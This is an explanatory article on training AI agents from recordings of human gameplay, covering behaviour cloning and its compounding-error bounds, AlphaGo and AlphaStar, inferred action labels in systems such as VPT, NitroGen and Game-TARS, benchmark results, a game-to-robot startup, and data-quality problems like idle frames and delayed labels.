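# Training AI on How People Play Games: Promise, Data Quality and Manipulated Play

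## How can a machine learn from people playing games?

Player data is the record of how people play a game: the pictures on the screen, the buttons they pressed, the choices they made and sometimes the messages they sent one another. AI researchers train programs on these records much as they train chatbots on written text. The program contains a great many numbers, and as it works through the examples, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them to bring the program's output closer to what the person did. Games suit this work because they are cheap and safe to experiment in and results are easy to measure, as Yue, Green and colleagues point out in *Pixels to Play* (2025).

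Games differ a good deal in what they record:

- Screen video holds the frames the player saw. People publish enormous amounts of it, but it shows only the effect of a button press, never the press itself.
- Input logs hold the times at which the player pressed keys or moved the mouse or stick.
- Game events are entries that the game's own software writes, such as "door opened" or "item sold".
- Replays are compact files from which the game can rebuild a whole match. For a board game, a list of the moves is enough.
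- Chat holds what players write or say to each other while they play.

Researchers often want several of these at once, lined up in time. *GameHorizon Suite* (2026), for example, pairs video with the player's actions and with written instructions, across 21 big-budget games. Such sets take effort to build, since few of the gameplay videos online come with keyboard and mouse records, as *Pixels to Keys* (2026) notes. What those videos lack is the action label, the record of which key or mouse movement belongs to which frame. (An inverse dynamics model, which infers the action from the frames around it, can supply a guess.)

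### One second of play

The system that Yue and colleagues built works at 20 steps a second, so one second of play becomes 20 training examples. Suppose someone in a shooting game runs towards a doorway and turns right to go through it. They hold down the W key for the whole second and start moving the mouse right about half a second in. The recording software cuts this second into 50-millisecond slices, each with one frame and one action label. The early labels are "W down, mouse still", and the later ones are "W down, mouse moving right".

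Mouse movement is continuous, so the researchers divide it into a fixed set of steps. The model takes in a frame and outputs probabilities for the keys and mouse steps. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the action the person took. An hour of play gives 72,000 examples of a frame paired with an action.

Most of them are repetitive. The player in the example held W through all twenty slices, so a model that is given the previous action can predict the next one fairly well by repeating it, without using the picture. Yue and colleagues ran into this problem. Their system had good prediction scores but played poorly until they removed past actions from its input.

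The same twenty pairs can be used in three ways. A researcher who wants to copy the player trains a model to predict the action from the frame. To learn how the game responds, the researcher instead trains a world model, which predicts the next frame from the current frame and the action. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, gives two examples: GameNGen, an interactive simulator that learned a game's responses from records of play, and Dreamer 4, which trains a policy inside a learned environment. The player's skill matters little for training a world model, as long as the recordings cover enough situations. The third use is to infer what goals would explain the player's actions.

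Self-play does without the recordings altogether. A program plays against copies of itself and learns from the games it has produced.

### Copying: behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning means training a policy to predict the action a person took in the same situation. A policy, written π, is the rule by which an agent picks its next action from what it observes, and π(a|s) is the probability that it gives to action a in situation s. Given N recorded pairs of situation and action, training looks for the policy with the smallest loss:

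L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

This is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to what the person did. If the policy gave the recorded action a probability of 0.9, that pair adds about 0.11 to the sum. At 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6, so the penalty is large when the policy gave almost all the probability to other actions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes behaviour cloning as the dominant way to learn from a fixed set of recordings. Much of the method's appeal is that it turns the whole problem into ordinary prediction.

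The formula has no term for winning or playing well. If seven in ten players turn left at a fork, the policy with the lowest loss also turns left seven times in ten, regardless of which way is better.

A less obvious difficulty is that the loss measures accuracy in situations that people reached, but when the policy plays, its own actions determine which situation comes next. If a policy has a 1% chance of error at each step, independent of the other steps, its chance of playing 100 steps without an error is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. At 20 steps a second, 100 steps take five seconds. After an error, the policy may be in a situation that no player reached, where the 1% error rate no longer applies.

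Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed this in two games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person demonstrated how to steer round a track that floats in space. The clone kept falling off, and more laps of demonstration did not help, because the laps were much alike and contained almost no examples of recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so it gave the clone no example of how to get unstuck. The clone often ended up right against an obstacle and stayed there.

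The same paper gives the standard worst-case bound. Let T be the number of steps in an episode, ε the policy's error rate in the situations the demonstrator met, and J the total cost of an episode in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Then, with π* for the demonstrator's policy,

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The bound grows with the square of T because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can spoil up to T steps after it. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the learner's total penalty can exceed the demonstrator's by up to 10 in an episode of 100 steps, and by up to 40 in one of 200 steps. At 1,000 steps the bound reaches 1,000, the maximum possible penalty for an episode of that length, so it no longer rules out any result.

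This is a worst case. The total error does grow that fast in some problems, but in many games players can usually recover from a mistake, for example by turning round after walking into a wall. Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner plays, the demonstrator marks what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again on all the data collected so far. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. This method is hard to use with an archive of a million old matches, because the people who played them are not available to mark what they would have done in the learner's situations.

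Later theory has found cases where the bound is lower and cases where it is higher. Foster and colleagues showed that with the logarithmic loss, the number of recorded episodes needed can grow only in proportion to T. Their result assumes a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation and a family of policies that includes the demonstrator's own. People are less consistent, and for demonstrators who act partly at random, Foster and colleagues found that growth with the square of T can be unavoidable unless mistakes are easy to recover from. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems with smooth controls, such as steering, where the error grows exponentially with the length of the episode and longer demonstrations do not help. None of these results shows how often a real game behaves like its worst case, so that has to be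 measured.

### Learning from reward, and inferring it

Reinforcement learning needs no examples of good play. An agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy to maximize the total reward it expects over an episode. Someone has to extract the reward from the game, for instance by reading the score or result from its software, and Yue and colleagues say this is why such systems usually play only one game. The update can resemble behaviour cloning, as it did in AlphaGo, the Go program that Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. AlphaGo's reward was zero until the end of the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The program cloned people by raising the log-probability of each move a person had made, and it learned from reward by applying the same update to its own moves, multiplied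 by the result. This made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely.

Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or its observed behaviour. The method models the player as an agent that maximises some unknown reward R(s, a), and looks for an R under which the recorded behaviour is the best available, or close to it. Most algorithms guess a reward, work out how an agent would behave under it, compare that with the recordings, revise the guess and repeat. If a player always walks the long way round to avoid a guarded bridge, a system that copies the player's actions learns the detour, while one that has inferred "avoid the guards" could take the bridge once the guards have gone. According to *Bridging Language and Action* (2023),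 an agent that has the intent behind the behaviour can cope with new situations and may even outdo the person it learned from. But the player might just like the riverside path. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls the problem ill-posed because several reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour.

### AlphaGo, AlphaStar and self-play

Go was a natural place to try learning from people because, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts, nobody had managed to write down good rules of thumb for it. Google DeepMind began AlphaGo with behaviour cloning, training a network to predict the human move in 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. The network predicted 57.0% of moves correctly in games it had not trained on, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result. A copy of the network then trained by playing earlier versions of itself, with the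 win-or-lose reward, and eventually beat the original in more than 80% of games. With an added search that looks ahead through possible moves, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil in October 2015.

The network trained on human games worked better inside the search than the stronger network trained by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because people consider a diverse range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning narrows down to a single best one. Human games worked poorly for training a network to predict the winner from a position. The network memorised the games (its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones) because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result. The team instead trained it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play.

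StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players build up economies and armies in real time, is a much larger problem. A match runs to thousands of actions, each picked from about 10²⁶ possibilities. DeepMind's program for it, AlphaStar, also started by imitating people, using anonymised games that Blizzard, the game's publisher, had released (DeepMind, 2019). The later paper *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that the team used 971,000 replays from the top 22% of players. Imitation alone put the program above 84% of ranked human players, and reinforcement learning against a league of its own variants took it above 99.8%.

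AlphaStar used human data throughout training. It was penalized for drifting away from the cloned policy, and at times it received extra reward for following a strategy sampled from a human game. The purpose was to help it explore. A policy that has learned to fight with ground units gets worse when it first tries aircraft, and random trial is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to make aircraft effective. In a simplified version of the experiment, the program's rating was 149 without any human data and 1,540 with all of it.

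A program can master Go without learning from human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero only the rules and started it from random moves. A search guided by its neural network chose each move, and the network then trained to predict both the search's choices and the eventual winner, which made later searches stronger. After 72 hours, the program won 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues suggest that training on human data may limit how well a program can play.

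AlphaZero, the more general successor, reached superhuman play in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go in less than a day. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero found each of the twelve most popular human chess openings on its own.

Self-play, however, requires that the program can play millions of games and that each game ends in a result a computer can score. Even then, in a game like StarCraft, plain self-play can cycle through strategies where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is why AlphaStar trained against a league of opponents.

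### Two hopes

People who collect player data hope to use it to teach a machine either skills or values. Those interested in skills want an agent that can handle a game it has not met before, and perhaps later other software or a robot. *NitroGen* (2026) pursued this goal by applying behaviour cloning to 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. Those interested in values hope that the choices people make in play, such as whether to share or to spare a beaten opponent, show something about what they care about, and that a system which learned from those choices would behave better towards people.

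Human play can help a machine learn skill, sometimes a great deal, but it is not necessary. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without it. No amount of self-play can teach a machine human values, because the rules of Go and the program's own games contain no information about what people care about. If play does reveal values, a machine needs recordings of people playing to learn them from games.

Skill can also be measured by who wins, which helps researchers choose training data. Vinyals and colleagues trained their cloned policy further on 16,000 games, all won by very highly rated players, and its win rate against the game's strongest built-in opponent rose from 87% to 96%. Anyone who hopes to learn values from play would have to make a similar selection, but would have no score to base it on.

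## How well does copying players work so far?

Policies that copy players can do a lot in games they have trained on, but it is less clear how much of that skill carries over to unfamiliar games. Some developers report good results, while an outside test found that three of these systems did about as well as guessing. One start-up says that a model trained on games can steer a robot after a few minutes of extra training.

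All of these systems need action labels, but most gameplay video lacks them. Researchers can infer the button presses from the video, read them from a controller display that some streamers put on screen, or record them while people play.

### Inferring the buttons from the video

OpenAI tried inferring players' actions from video of Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things with them. The company paid people to play while software recorded their keyboard and mouse input, for 1,962 hours in all (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022, *Video PreTraining (VPT)*). The team used these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers a player's actions from the video, and then used the model to label a much larger collection of web video with those actions.

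The plan depends on past actions being easier to infer than future ones are to predict. Writing o for a frame and a for an action, a policy estimates

π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

from the frames up to the present, while the inverse dynamics model estimates

p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, …, o_T)

from the whole clip, including what happened next. If the view swings right between two frames, the player probably moved the mouse right, and the model doesn't need to know why. A policy has to predict the turn before it happens, so it needs some idea of what the player is trying to do. Baker and colleagues found that the inverse dynamics model was about a hundred times more data-efficient than behaviour cloning on the same recordings.

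On recordings held back from training, the model got 90.6% of keypresses right. For mouse movement it reached an R² of 0.97. (R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that a model accounts for, so 1 would be perfect.)

The team searched the web for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. It kept about 70,000 hours after dropping segments from other game modes and segments with logos or the player's face over the picture. The inverse dynamics model labelled the remaining video. Ordinary behaviour cloning on those labels took about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

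The team could have managed with much less paid play. They repeated the labelling with inverse dynamics models trained on fewer hours of recorded play. Policies learned to craft (combine materials into objects) only when the labelling model had trained on at least 10 hours, and they stopped improving at around 100. Baker and colleagues estimated that the paid play needed would cost about $2,000. Recording as many hours as the team got from the web would have cost millions.

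The clone learned to chop down trees, which requires holding the attack button for 60 steps in a row. A program that pressed the button at random half the time would manage this about once in a billion billion attempts. The clone also turned logs into planks and planks into crafting tables, which takes a practised player about 50 seconds. But it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for OpenAI's contractors.

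Further training helped when the recordings were well chosen. The team asked contractors to build a simple house in ten minutes and trained the clone on those sessions. The clone then made over 200 times as many crafting tables as before and began to make wooden and stone tools. Further training on web videos of players starting a new world raised its crafting rate 5.5 times but produced no new skills.

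For the hardest task, making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new world, the team switched to reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way. A policy that started from random weights got almost no reward. One that started from the clone learned to build furnaces but never smelted iron. The best policy started from the clone after further training on the new-world videos. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes (compared with 57% for people given the same goal), found diamonds in almost 20% (people 15%) and made the diamond pickaxe in 2.5% (people 12%). Its training took about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, or more than 20 years of game time.

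The best-known result of this work came from combining copying with reward. Copying gave the agent habits that made it likely to find the next reward by chance. As with AlphaStar, the team also penalised the policy for drifting away from the one learned by copying. Without that penalty, the agent forgot skills before it reached the stage where they were useful, and it never got beyond crafting tables.

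The prediction loss was a poor measure of how well the clone played. On the contractors' recordings, the loss began to rise after seven passes through the web data, which normally suggests that a model has started to memorise. But the clone did not play worse, and it kept becoming a better starting point for further training.

### Reading the controller on the screen

Some players show a small gamepad in a corner of their video, with buttons that light up when pressed. The habit began among speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible. A team from NVIDIA and several universities used these pictures to build *NitroGen*. Software reads the button presses from the picture instead of inferring them from the gameplay, so *Cortex* (2026), a paper on cloning players of the shooter Quake, calls it inaccurate to describe these labels as the output of an inverse dynamics model.

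The team collected 71,000 hours of video from 818 people. The gamepads shown in the videos vary a lot in style and transparency, so the software first has to find them. It takes 25 frames from each video, compares them with about 300 pictures of common controllers, and accepts a match if at least 20 distinctive points line up. It then crops out the gamepad.

A second model takes two consecutive crops and outputs which buttons are down and where each joystick is on an 11-by-11 grid. To train it, the team pasted gamepads in random states onto gameplay frames, which produced 8 million images with known answers and no hand labeling.

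Finally, the team discarded stretches in which the player did little, leaving 40,000 hours of video, and covered the gamepad shown on screen. Otherwise the policy could have learned to read the buttons off the gamepad, which would be useless in a game that doesn't show one.

To check the labels, the team recorded play in six games along with the actual inputs. Button accuracy averaged 0.96 per frame, and the R² for joystick positions was 0.84. These figures are hard to compare with OpenAI's 90.6% and 0.97, which are for a keyboard and mouse in a single game. Accuracy per frame can also overstate how good the labels are, since most buttons are not pressed most of the time and software that always predicted "not pressed" would often be right.

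The policy takes one frame, shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, and produces the next 16 actions. It uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them in 16 small steps until they form a plausible sequence of actions. The team also tried giving it past frames and found no benefit. The agent reacts quickly to what is in front of it, but it can't plan far ahead or follow instructions.

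The team tested the agent on 30 tasks in 10 commercial games, such as beating a boss or reaching a certain place. The agent attempted each task five times, and people judged the results. It completed a fair share of tasks across games that look and play quite differently. It did about as well in levels the game generates afresh as in fixed levels the agent might have memorised. The test software froze the game while the model worked out its next actions, so these results do not show that the agent could keep up in real time.

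### What a 52% gain means

The most quoted figure from *NitroGen* is an improvement of up to 52% on unseen games. The team trained the policy on all games but one, then trained it further on a limited number of recordings of the missing game. The improvement is relative to a model of the same design trained from scratch on the same recordings with the same amount of computation.

Suppose the model trained from scratch completes 40% of its tasks. A 10% relative gain would raise that to 44%, and a 52% relative gain would raise it to about 61%.

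The team did this with two games. The gain, averaged across different amounts of data, was 10% on a roguelike (a game with randomly generated levels) seen from above at an angle and 25% on a 3D action role-playing game. The 52% gain was on combat tasks in the role-playing game when the model had only 30 hours of recordings of it. With the same 30 hours, navigation improved by 25% and tasks specific to that game by 5%.

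That pattern is believable. Combat and navigation are similar in many games, and action role-playing games made up 35% of the training hours, so the training data included plenty of both. The model had little chance to learn a mechanic that exists in only one game.

The comparison is a good measure of what the other thousand games contributed. It is a weaker test of how the policy would play a new game with no preparation, because both models had already trained on recordings of it. Luo and colleagues' survey distinguishes reusing a learning method from transferring a trained policy. OpenAI's method could be repeated for another game, but its policy could play only Minecraft. Some of what NitroGen's policy learned does transfer to a new game, but the policy still needs recordings from that game to make use of it.

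### Recording the inputs

The most direct approach is to have people play with software that records their keyboard and mouse inputs, which then serve as the labels. This requires recruiting players. *GameHorizon Suite* hired 100 experienced players, trained them to use its recorder, and collected 5,000 hours of play containing 411 million key and mouse events.

Pixels2Play, a system Yue and colleagues described in 2025, combined labels recorded from paid players with labels that an inverse dynamics model inferred for public video. To measure what the public video added, the researchers trained one policy on all the players' recordings, a second on a tenth of them, and a third on that same tenth plus public video.

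They scored each policy by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, so a perfect predictor would score 1. With only a tenth of the recordings, the best score was 1.40. Adding the inferred labels lowered it to 1.08, a fall in average loss from about 0.34 to 0.08. The policy with all the real recordings did better still. Inferred labels can therefore replace a good part of the paid play, at least for predicting what people do.

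Pixels2Play's skill is less certain because the researchers judged it by watching it play. They put it at the level of a novice in simple games on Roblox, a platform for user-made games, and in some old MS-DOS titles. The training video was compressed but the live game picture was not, so the policy received images unlike those it had learned from. Varying the amount of compression during training made it more robust to this difference.

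A larger version followed in January 2026. With *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) released more than 8,300 hours of recorded play, the model and its code. They say their best model plays a variety of 3D games at a level competitive with people and runs in real time on a consumer graphics card.

The title refers to the problem of the held-down W key. The researchers had first dealt with it by hiding past actions from the policy, which limited what the policy could learn. In the racing game Need for Speed, for example, a player can shift into gear at any point during the countdown, and a policy that can't see its earlier actions can't learn that the shift becomes more likely as the countdown goes on. The researchers expected to restore the action history once they had more data and a larger model. According to *Cortex*, the newer model does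 train with the true past actions and a history of 200 frames.

*Cortex* also reports that under 1% of the training data consists of recordings of people correcting the agent. This is similar to DAgger in that the recordings show how to recover from a mistake.

### Thinking aloud: Game-TARS

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built a more ambitious system called *Game-TARS* (2025). It took a vision-language model, which handles pictures and text, and trained it further on over 500 billion tokens (small units of data, such as pieces of words). The training data included more than 20,000 hours of game recordings, as well as records of people and programs using ordinary software. Game-TARS can also reason in words before it acts, whereas Pixels2Play is a small model built for speed.

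It gets this ability partly from the players, whom ByteDance asked to say what they were thinking as they played, at least three times a minute at important moments. The team preferred this to having a model invent reasons afterwards, since it is nearly impossible to reconstruct what a player had in mind. One program transcribed the speech, a language model tidied it, and another step moved each remark next to the action it best explained. The trained agent writes out a thought only occasionally, because doing so every 50 to 100 milliseconds would be slow and mostly pointless.

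Small delays in the recorder made each action appear slightly later in the recordings than the frame in which it took effect. A policy trained on such data can learn to infer each action from its visible result. In effect it becomes an inverse dynamics model, which is no use for playing because future frames aren't available during play. The team corrected the timing by tracking the mouse cursor on the screen, comparing its path with the recorded mouse movements, and shifting the actions to match.

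Game-TARS also deals with repeated actions differently from Pixels2Play. In ByteDance's data, over 90% of actions were the same as the one before. The training loss therefore gives the k-th identical action in a row a weight of

ω = γᵏ⁻¹, with γ = 1/2.

The first step of holding W gets full weight, the second gets half, the third a quarter, and so on. All twenty steps of the run towards the doorway together count for just under two full steps. The step where the player makes a decision and begins to turn gets full weight again. OpenAI had removed steps in which the player did nothing, which the ByteDance team considers a mistake because waiting is sometimes the right move.

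In ByteDance's own tests, its model Game-TARS had about twice the success rate of the previous best model on Minecraft tasks. It came close to the performance of first-time human players in 3D web games it had not trained on, and in shooting games it beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, which were leading general models at the time. ByteDance also found that, with a small training set, raw keyboard and mouse control did no better than higher-level commands such as "double-click here". Raw control did better only with much more data.

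### An outside test

*GameHorizon Suite* tests 47 models on the same questions, which are based on its own recordings of big-budget games. The part about actions has 1,000 questions. For each one, the model gets frames from a recording and a short instruction, and has to pick the player's actual sequence of actions from four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Big-budget games | Minecraft |
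|---|---|---|
| NitroGen | 22.0% | not reported |
| Pixels2Play (2026 version) | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| JARVIS-VLA | 28.1% | 54.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B (general model) | 53.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra (general model) | 69.4% | not reported |

JARVIS-VLA is a game agent trained on OpenAI's Minecraft data, which is also the source of the Minecraft questions. The 44 general models, which answer questions about pictures, averaged 57.3% on the big-budget games, and even the weakest scored 44.7%. Game-TARS was not among the three game agents tested.

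The researchers tested the game agents and the general models slightly differently. The game agents can't answer questions, so the researchers let them produce actions and looked for the option that matched best. If nothing matched, the answer counted as wrong, which is how NitroGen could score below chance. The researchers also had to translate NitroGen's gamepad actions into keys and mouse movements. The general models could read the instruction, which helped them a lot. On a smaller set of questions, four of them averaged 58.6% with the instruction and 44.5% without it.

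Recognising an action is also different from choosing one. The general models were looking at frames in which the player was already carrying out the action. When the same four models had to predict what the player would do next from the frames alone, their average fell to 34.6%. This prediction task is closer to what a policy has to do, and it leaves a much smaller gap.

Still, the scoring doesn't explain everything. JARVIS-VLA scored 54.2% under the same matching procedure in the game it knew, so a cloned policy can do well on such questions. Its score fell by almost half in other games. The simplest interpretation is that these policies predict players well in familiar games and hardly at all in others. Some of the 21 games in the test may also have been familiar to NitroGen, because Luo and colleagues include a picture of it playing one of them, The Witcher 3.

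A poor score also doesn't prove that an agent plays badly. There is often more than one sensible thing to do, and a policy that goes left round a tree gets no credit if the recorded player went right. A live test in Minecraft included only 12 of the general models and gave them 20 longer tasks, such as getting milk, making a cake and putting it on a table. GPT-6 Astra completed 9, and ten of the twelve models completed no more than 2. So general models are ahead at interpreting recorded play, but they are far from reliable at playing a game themselves.

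They are also slower. Each step of a live task could use up to 400 calls to the model, whereas a small cloned policy produces 20 actions a second on a home computer. *GameHorizon Suite* describes a trade-off in which agents built for fast control give up much of their capacity to plan.

### Practice in games made for the purpose

Some of the most recent work uses human recordings mainly for initial training. *Player-1* (2026), from the National University of Singapore, Nanyang Technological University and the games company Tencent, first trains models on 6,044 selected recordings, each with instructions and a written description of the screen. The agent then practises by reinforcement learning in sixteen small 2D and 3D environments that the researchers built around skills many games share.

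The practice improved control well beyond what copying had achieved, including in games outside the sixteen. Skills transferred better when the agent practiced in a wider range of environments. The agent also combined several keys and mouse movements more often than after copying alone. This fits the Minecraft results, where most of the improvement after cloning came from training with rewards, but here the aim is skill that works in more than one game.

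*From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) trains a policy without newly collected human play. Its software generates small games, each meant to teach a particular skill, and rejects those that are trivial or that an agent could win without reading the instructions. A scripted program with access to the solution then plays each game, and the policy learns by behaviour cloning from this program, whose competence and purpose are known.

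If this approach holds up, there will be less reason to collect huge amounts of human play to teach skill, although *Player-1* still starts from human play. Commercial video games rarely provide a usable score like the one that made self-play possible in Go, but generated games can.

### From games to robots

General Intuition, founded in 2025, hopes to use records of play to teach machines to act in the physical world. Its sister company Medal, a site where players share clips of their games, supplies the training data. InvestGame, a site that covers games investment, puts Medal's audience at more than 17 million people a month. OpenAI reportedly offered $500 million for Medal in 2024 to get the video, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

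GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $133.7M in record deal* called the company's first round perhaps the largest seed round in gaming history. The company raised another $320 million in the last week of June 2026, according to The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026), bringing the total to about $454 million. IO+'s *Jeff Bezos invests in Dutch AI startup General Intuition* (2026) gives the valuation as $2.3 billion and names Jeff Bezos and former Google chief Eric Schmidt among the investors.

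The company argues that AI can learn things from people's actions that it can't learn from text or passive video. If a clip of someone running round a corner includes the player's inputs, it shows not just the corner but what a person does on reaching it and how the view changes as a result. Playing a first-person game and controlling a robot with a camera both require turning a moving picture into steering.

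The main evidence comes from a four-legged robot. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports that General Intuition took a model trained entirely on games, trained it further on eight minutes of real-world robot data, and had it control the robot in an office. The robot had only a front camera. People walked past, and objects appeared in its way. Pim de Witte, the chief executive, told GamesBeat in *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models* that the move to real robots had come much faster than expected.

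Eight minutes at 20 actions a second is only 9,600 examples, fewer than a single player produces in an evening. It seems unlikely that so few examples would be enough for a model to learn to avoid people who are moving, so the earlier training probably helped.

It is harder to say how much of that came from the recorded actions. The test of NitroGen on held-out games included a model trained from scratch on the same data, and a robot test needs the same kind of comparison. One model would train only on the eight minutes. Another would train on ordinary video without actions before getting the eight minutes, because the company claims that the actions are what matter. If the game-trained model then had fewer collisions than both, in offices new to all three, that would be good evidence for the claim.

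How well copying players works also depends on which part of the job the model does. Steering round a colleague is a lot like steering round another player, but players never have to keep four legs balanced on a slippery floor, because the game's software moves the character's legs. Luo and colleagues note more generally that sharing a pretrained model between two settings does not by itself demonstrate transfer.

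Both the demonstration and the assessment of it come from General Intuition, which was in talks with investors about another funding round when de Witte spoke to GamesBeat. That is no reason to think the robot failed, but a successful run in one office is much weaker evidence than a success rate measured independently over many runs and compared with another model's.

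## What is wrong with ordinary gameplay recordings?

Most people who record their play do it for an audience or friends, not to teach a machine. Even players paid by researchers pause, react late and follow their own habits. A model trained to predict their actions learns all of this along with their skill, even when nobody has cheated. The model often scores well on recordings held back from training but plays badly, so many of these faults appear only when it plays the game.

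### Frames in which nobody presses anything

If a player presses nothing in 65% of frames, a model that always predicts "nothing" is right 65% of the time but can't play. A somewhat better model can also leave the character standing still if it gives "nothing" a probability of 0.6 in most situations and the software always picks the most likely action.

In OpenAI's Minecraft project, players did nothing in 35% of steps, but early versions of the model trained to imitate them often did nothing in more than 95%. One likely reason is that the picture hardly changes while a character stands still, so once the model stops, it keeps receiving images that make it likely to stay still. A person may start moving again for reasons that aren't on the screen, such as returning from a break.

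The usual remedy is to delete idle frames. *NitroGen* found that a policy trained on all 71,000 hours of video too often did nothing, so it kept only the chunks with a button or joystick input in at least half of the time steps. This left 55% of the data, or about 40,000 hours.

This rule throws away some skilled play. A player presses few buttons while waiting for a guard to pass, watching a boss to learn its attacks, or holding fire when an opponent has stopped fighting. Such chunks can fail the test while aimless running passes, so the policy learns from players who always seem busy. *Learning by Viewing* (2023), a paper on automated game testing, gives the simple example of a player waiting a couple of seconds for a ball to drop onto the paddle. Its recorder stores a long enough wait as a separate action with a duration.

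In *CrafterDojo*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) tried a more selective filter in Crafter, a simple 2D survival game. About half of the actions in their recordings were idle. Deleting all of them harmed behaviours that require deliberate waiting, such as sheltering from monsters, so they deleted only idle runs shorter than 20 steps and any idle steps while the character slept. This cut idle actions to 3% of the data and improved the clone's play, though the recordings came from trained programs rather than people.

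OpenAI's team settled on nearly the opposite rule, deleting runs of three or more idle steps. This worked slightly better than deleting every idle step or deleting only runs of 21 or more. Both teams may be right about their own data, because a person who does nothing for a minute may have left the room, while a program's long pauses are more likely to serve a purpose.

The game's own records can sometimes show which kind of pause it was. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that can use any of 44 skills or do nothing. Doing nothing was the most common choice in the logs of human play. The researchers discarded pauses in which the character had no skill available, for instance because an opponent had stunned it, and kept those in which it did. This required knowing which skills were available at each moment, which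 is hard to tell from a web video.

Deleting frames also distorts time. If a filter cuts a three-second wait for a lift, the frames before and after the wait become adjacent, and a model can learn that lifts arrive instantly. *SCAP* (2026), a paper on training robots from demonstrations, removes nearly motionless frames, so a sequence of 32 target positions no longer covers a fixed length of time, although the data keep the original timestamps.

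Marking idle stretches seems better than deleting them, because later users may need them. *GameHorizon Suite* comes close to this. Before adding written instructions, it filtered out long cutscenes without input and moments when the player switched to another window, about 13% of the recordings, but the keyboard and mouse records remain available for all 5,000 hours. Another option is to give idle frames less weight. The halving rule in Game-TARS gives full weight to the first step of a wait, but soon gives almost none to the choice to keep waiting.

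### Labels that are late, wrong or ambiguous

People take time to react. If a player needs 200 milliseconds to fire at an enemy who steps into view, a recording at 20 frames a second will have four frames that show the enemy but are labelled "not firing". A model trained on those frames learns to hold fire when it should shoot. *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (2020), which cloned human players in a range of old and modern games, examined this mismatch between what is on the screen and what the player does. Shifting every label a few frames earlier can pair "fire" with the frame that prompted it, but no single shift suits every action, because reaction times vary and a player who expected the enemy may fire without delay.

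Software also adds delays. In NitroGen's videos, the on-screen gamepad lights up slightly after the player presses the button, and the program that reads the gamepad display makes further mistakes. Consistent errors are harder to correct for than random ones. If one label in ten is wrong at random, the policy with the lowest loss gives wrong actions a total probability of 10%, and always choosing the most likely action removes most of the damage. But when every label is three frames late, the most likely action is late too, and more data of the same kind won't help.

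Even a correct label can be misleading. *CLAW* (2026), a paper on world models, looked at moments in Crafter when a player gives a command and the screen barely changes, as might happen when walking into a wall, and at moments when the player does nothing and the scene changes a good deal. An inverse dynamics model infers commands from the frames alone, so it is likely to miss the command in the first case and may infer one that was never given in the second.

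Cleaning can introduce errors as well. The pipeline in *ActSWM* (2026) reduces mouse movement to turning or not turning, with a threshold of 3 pixels per frame, so slow, careful aim corrections can disappear from the labels. It also drops a fixed period after each death in sources that record deaths, which makes sense if the player's keys do nothing during that time.

Players also set up their controllers differently. If the same push of the stick turns one player's view by 2 degrees per frame and another's by 4, a policy that copies both will tend to turn too far on one setting and not far enough on the other. Custom button layouts are worse, since the same button may make one player jump and another reload. *NitroGen* lists both problems among the sources of noise in its data.

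Researchers can save each player's settings with the recording, or translate each input into the action it triggers in the game. *GameHorizon Suite* translates the inputs when it prepares its written instructions, using a list of controls for each game (in Cyberpunk 2077, for example, Shift means sprint). But a left click can attack or select an item, so a vision-language model uses the frames to identify the action, and its mistakes become part of the data.

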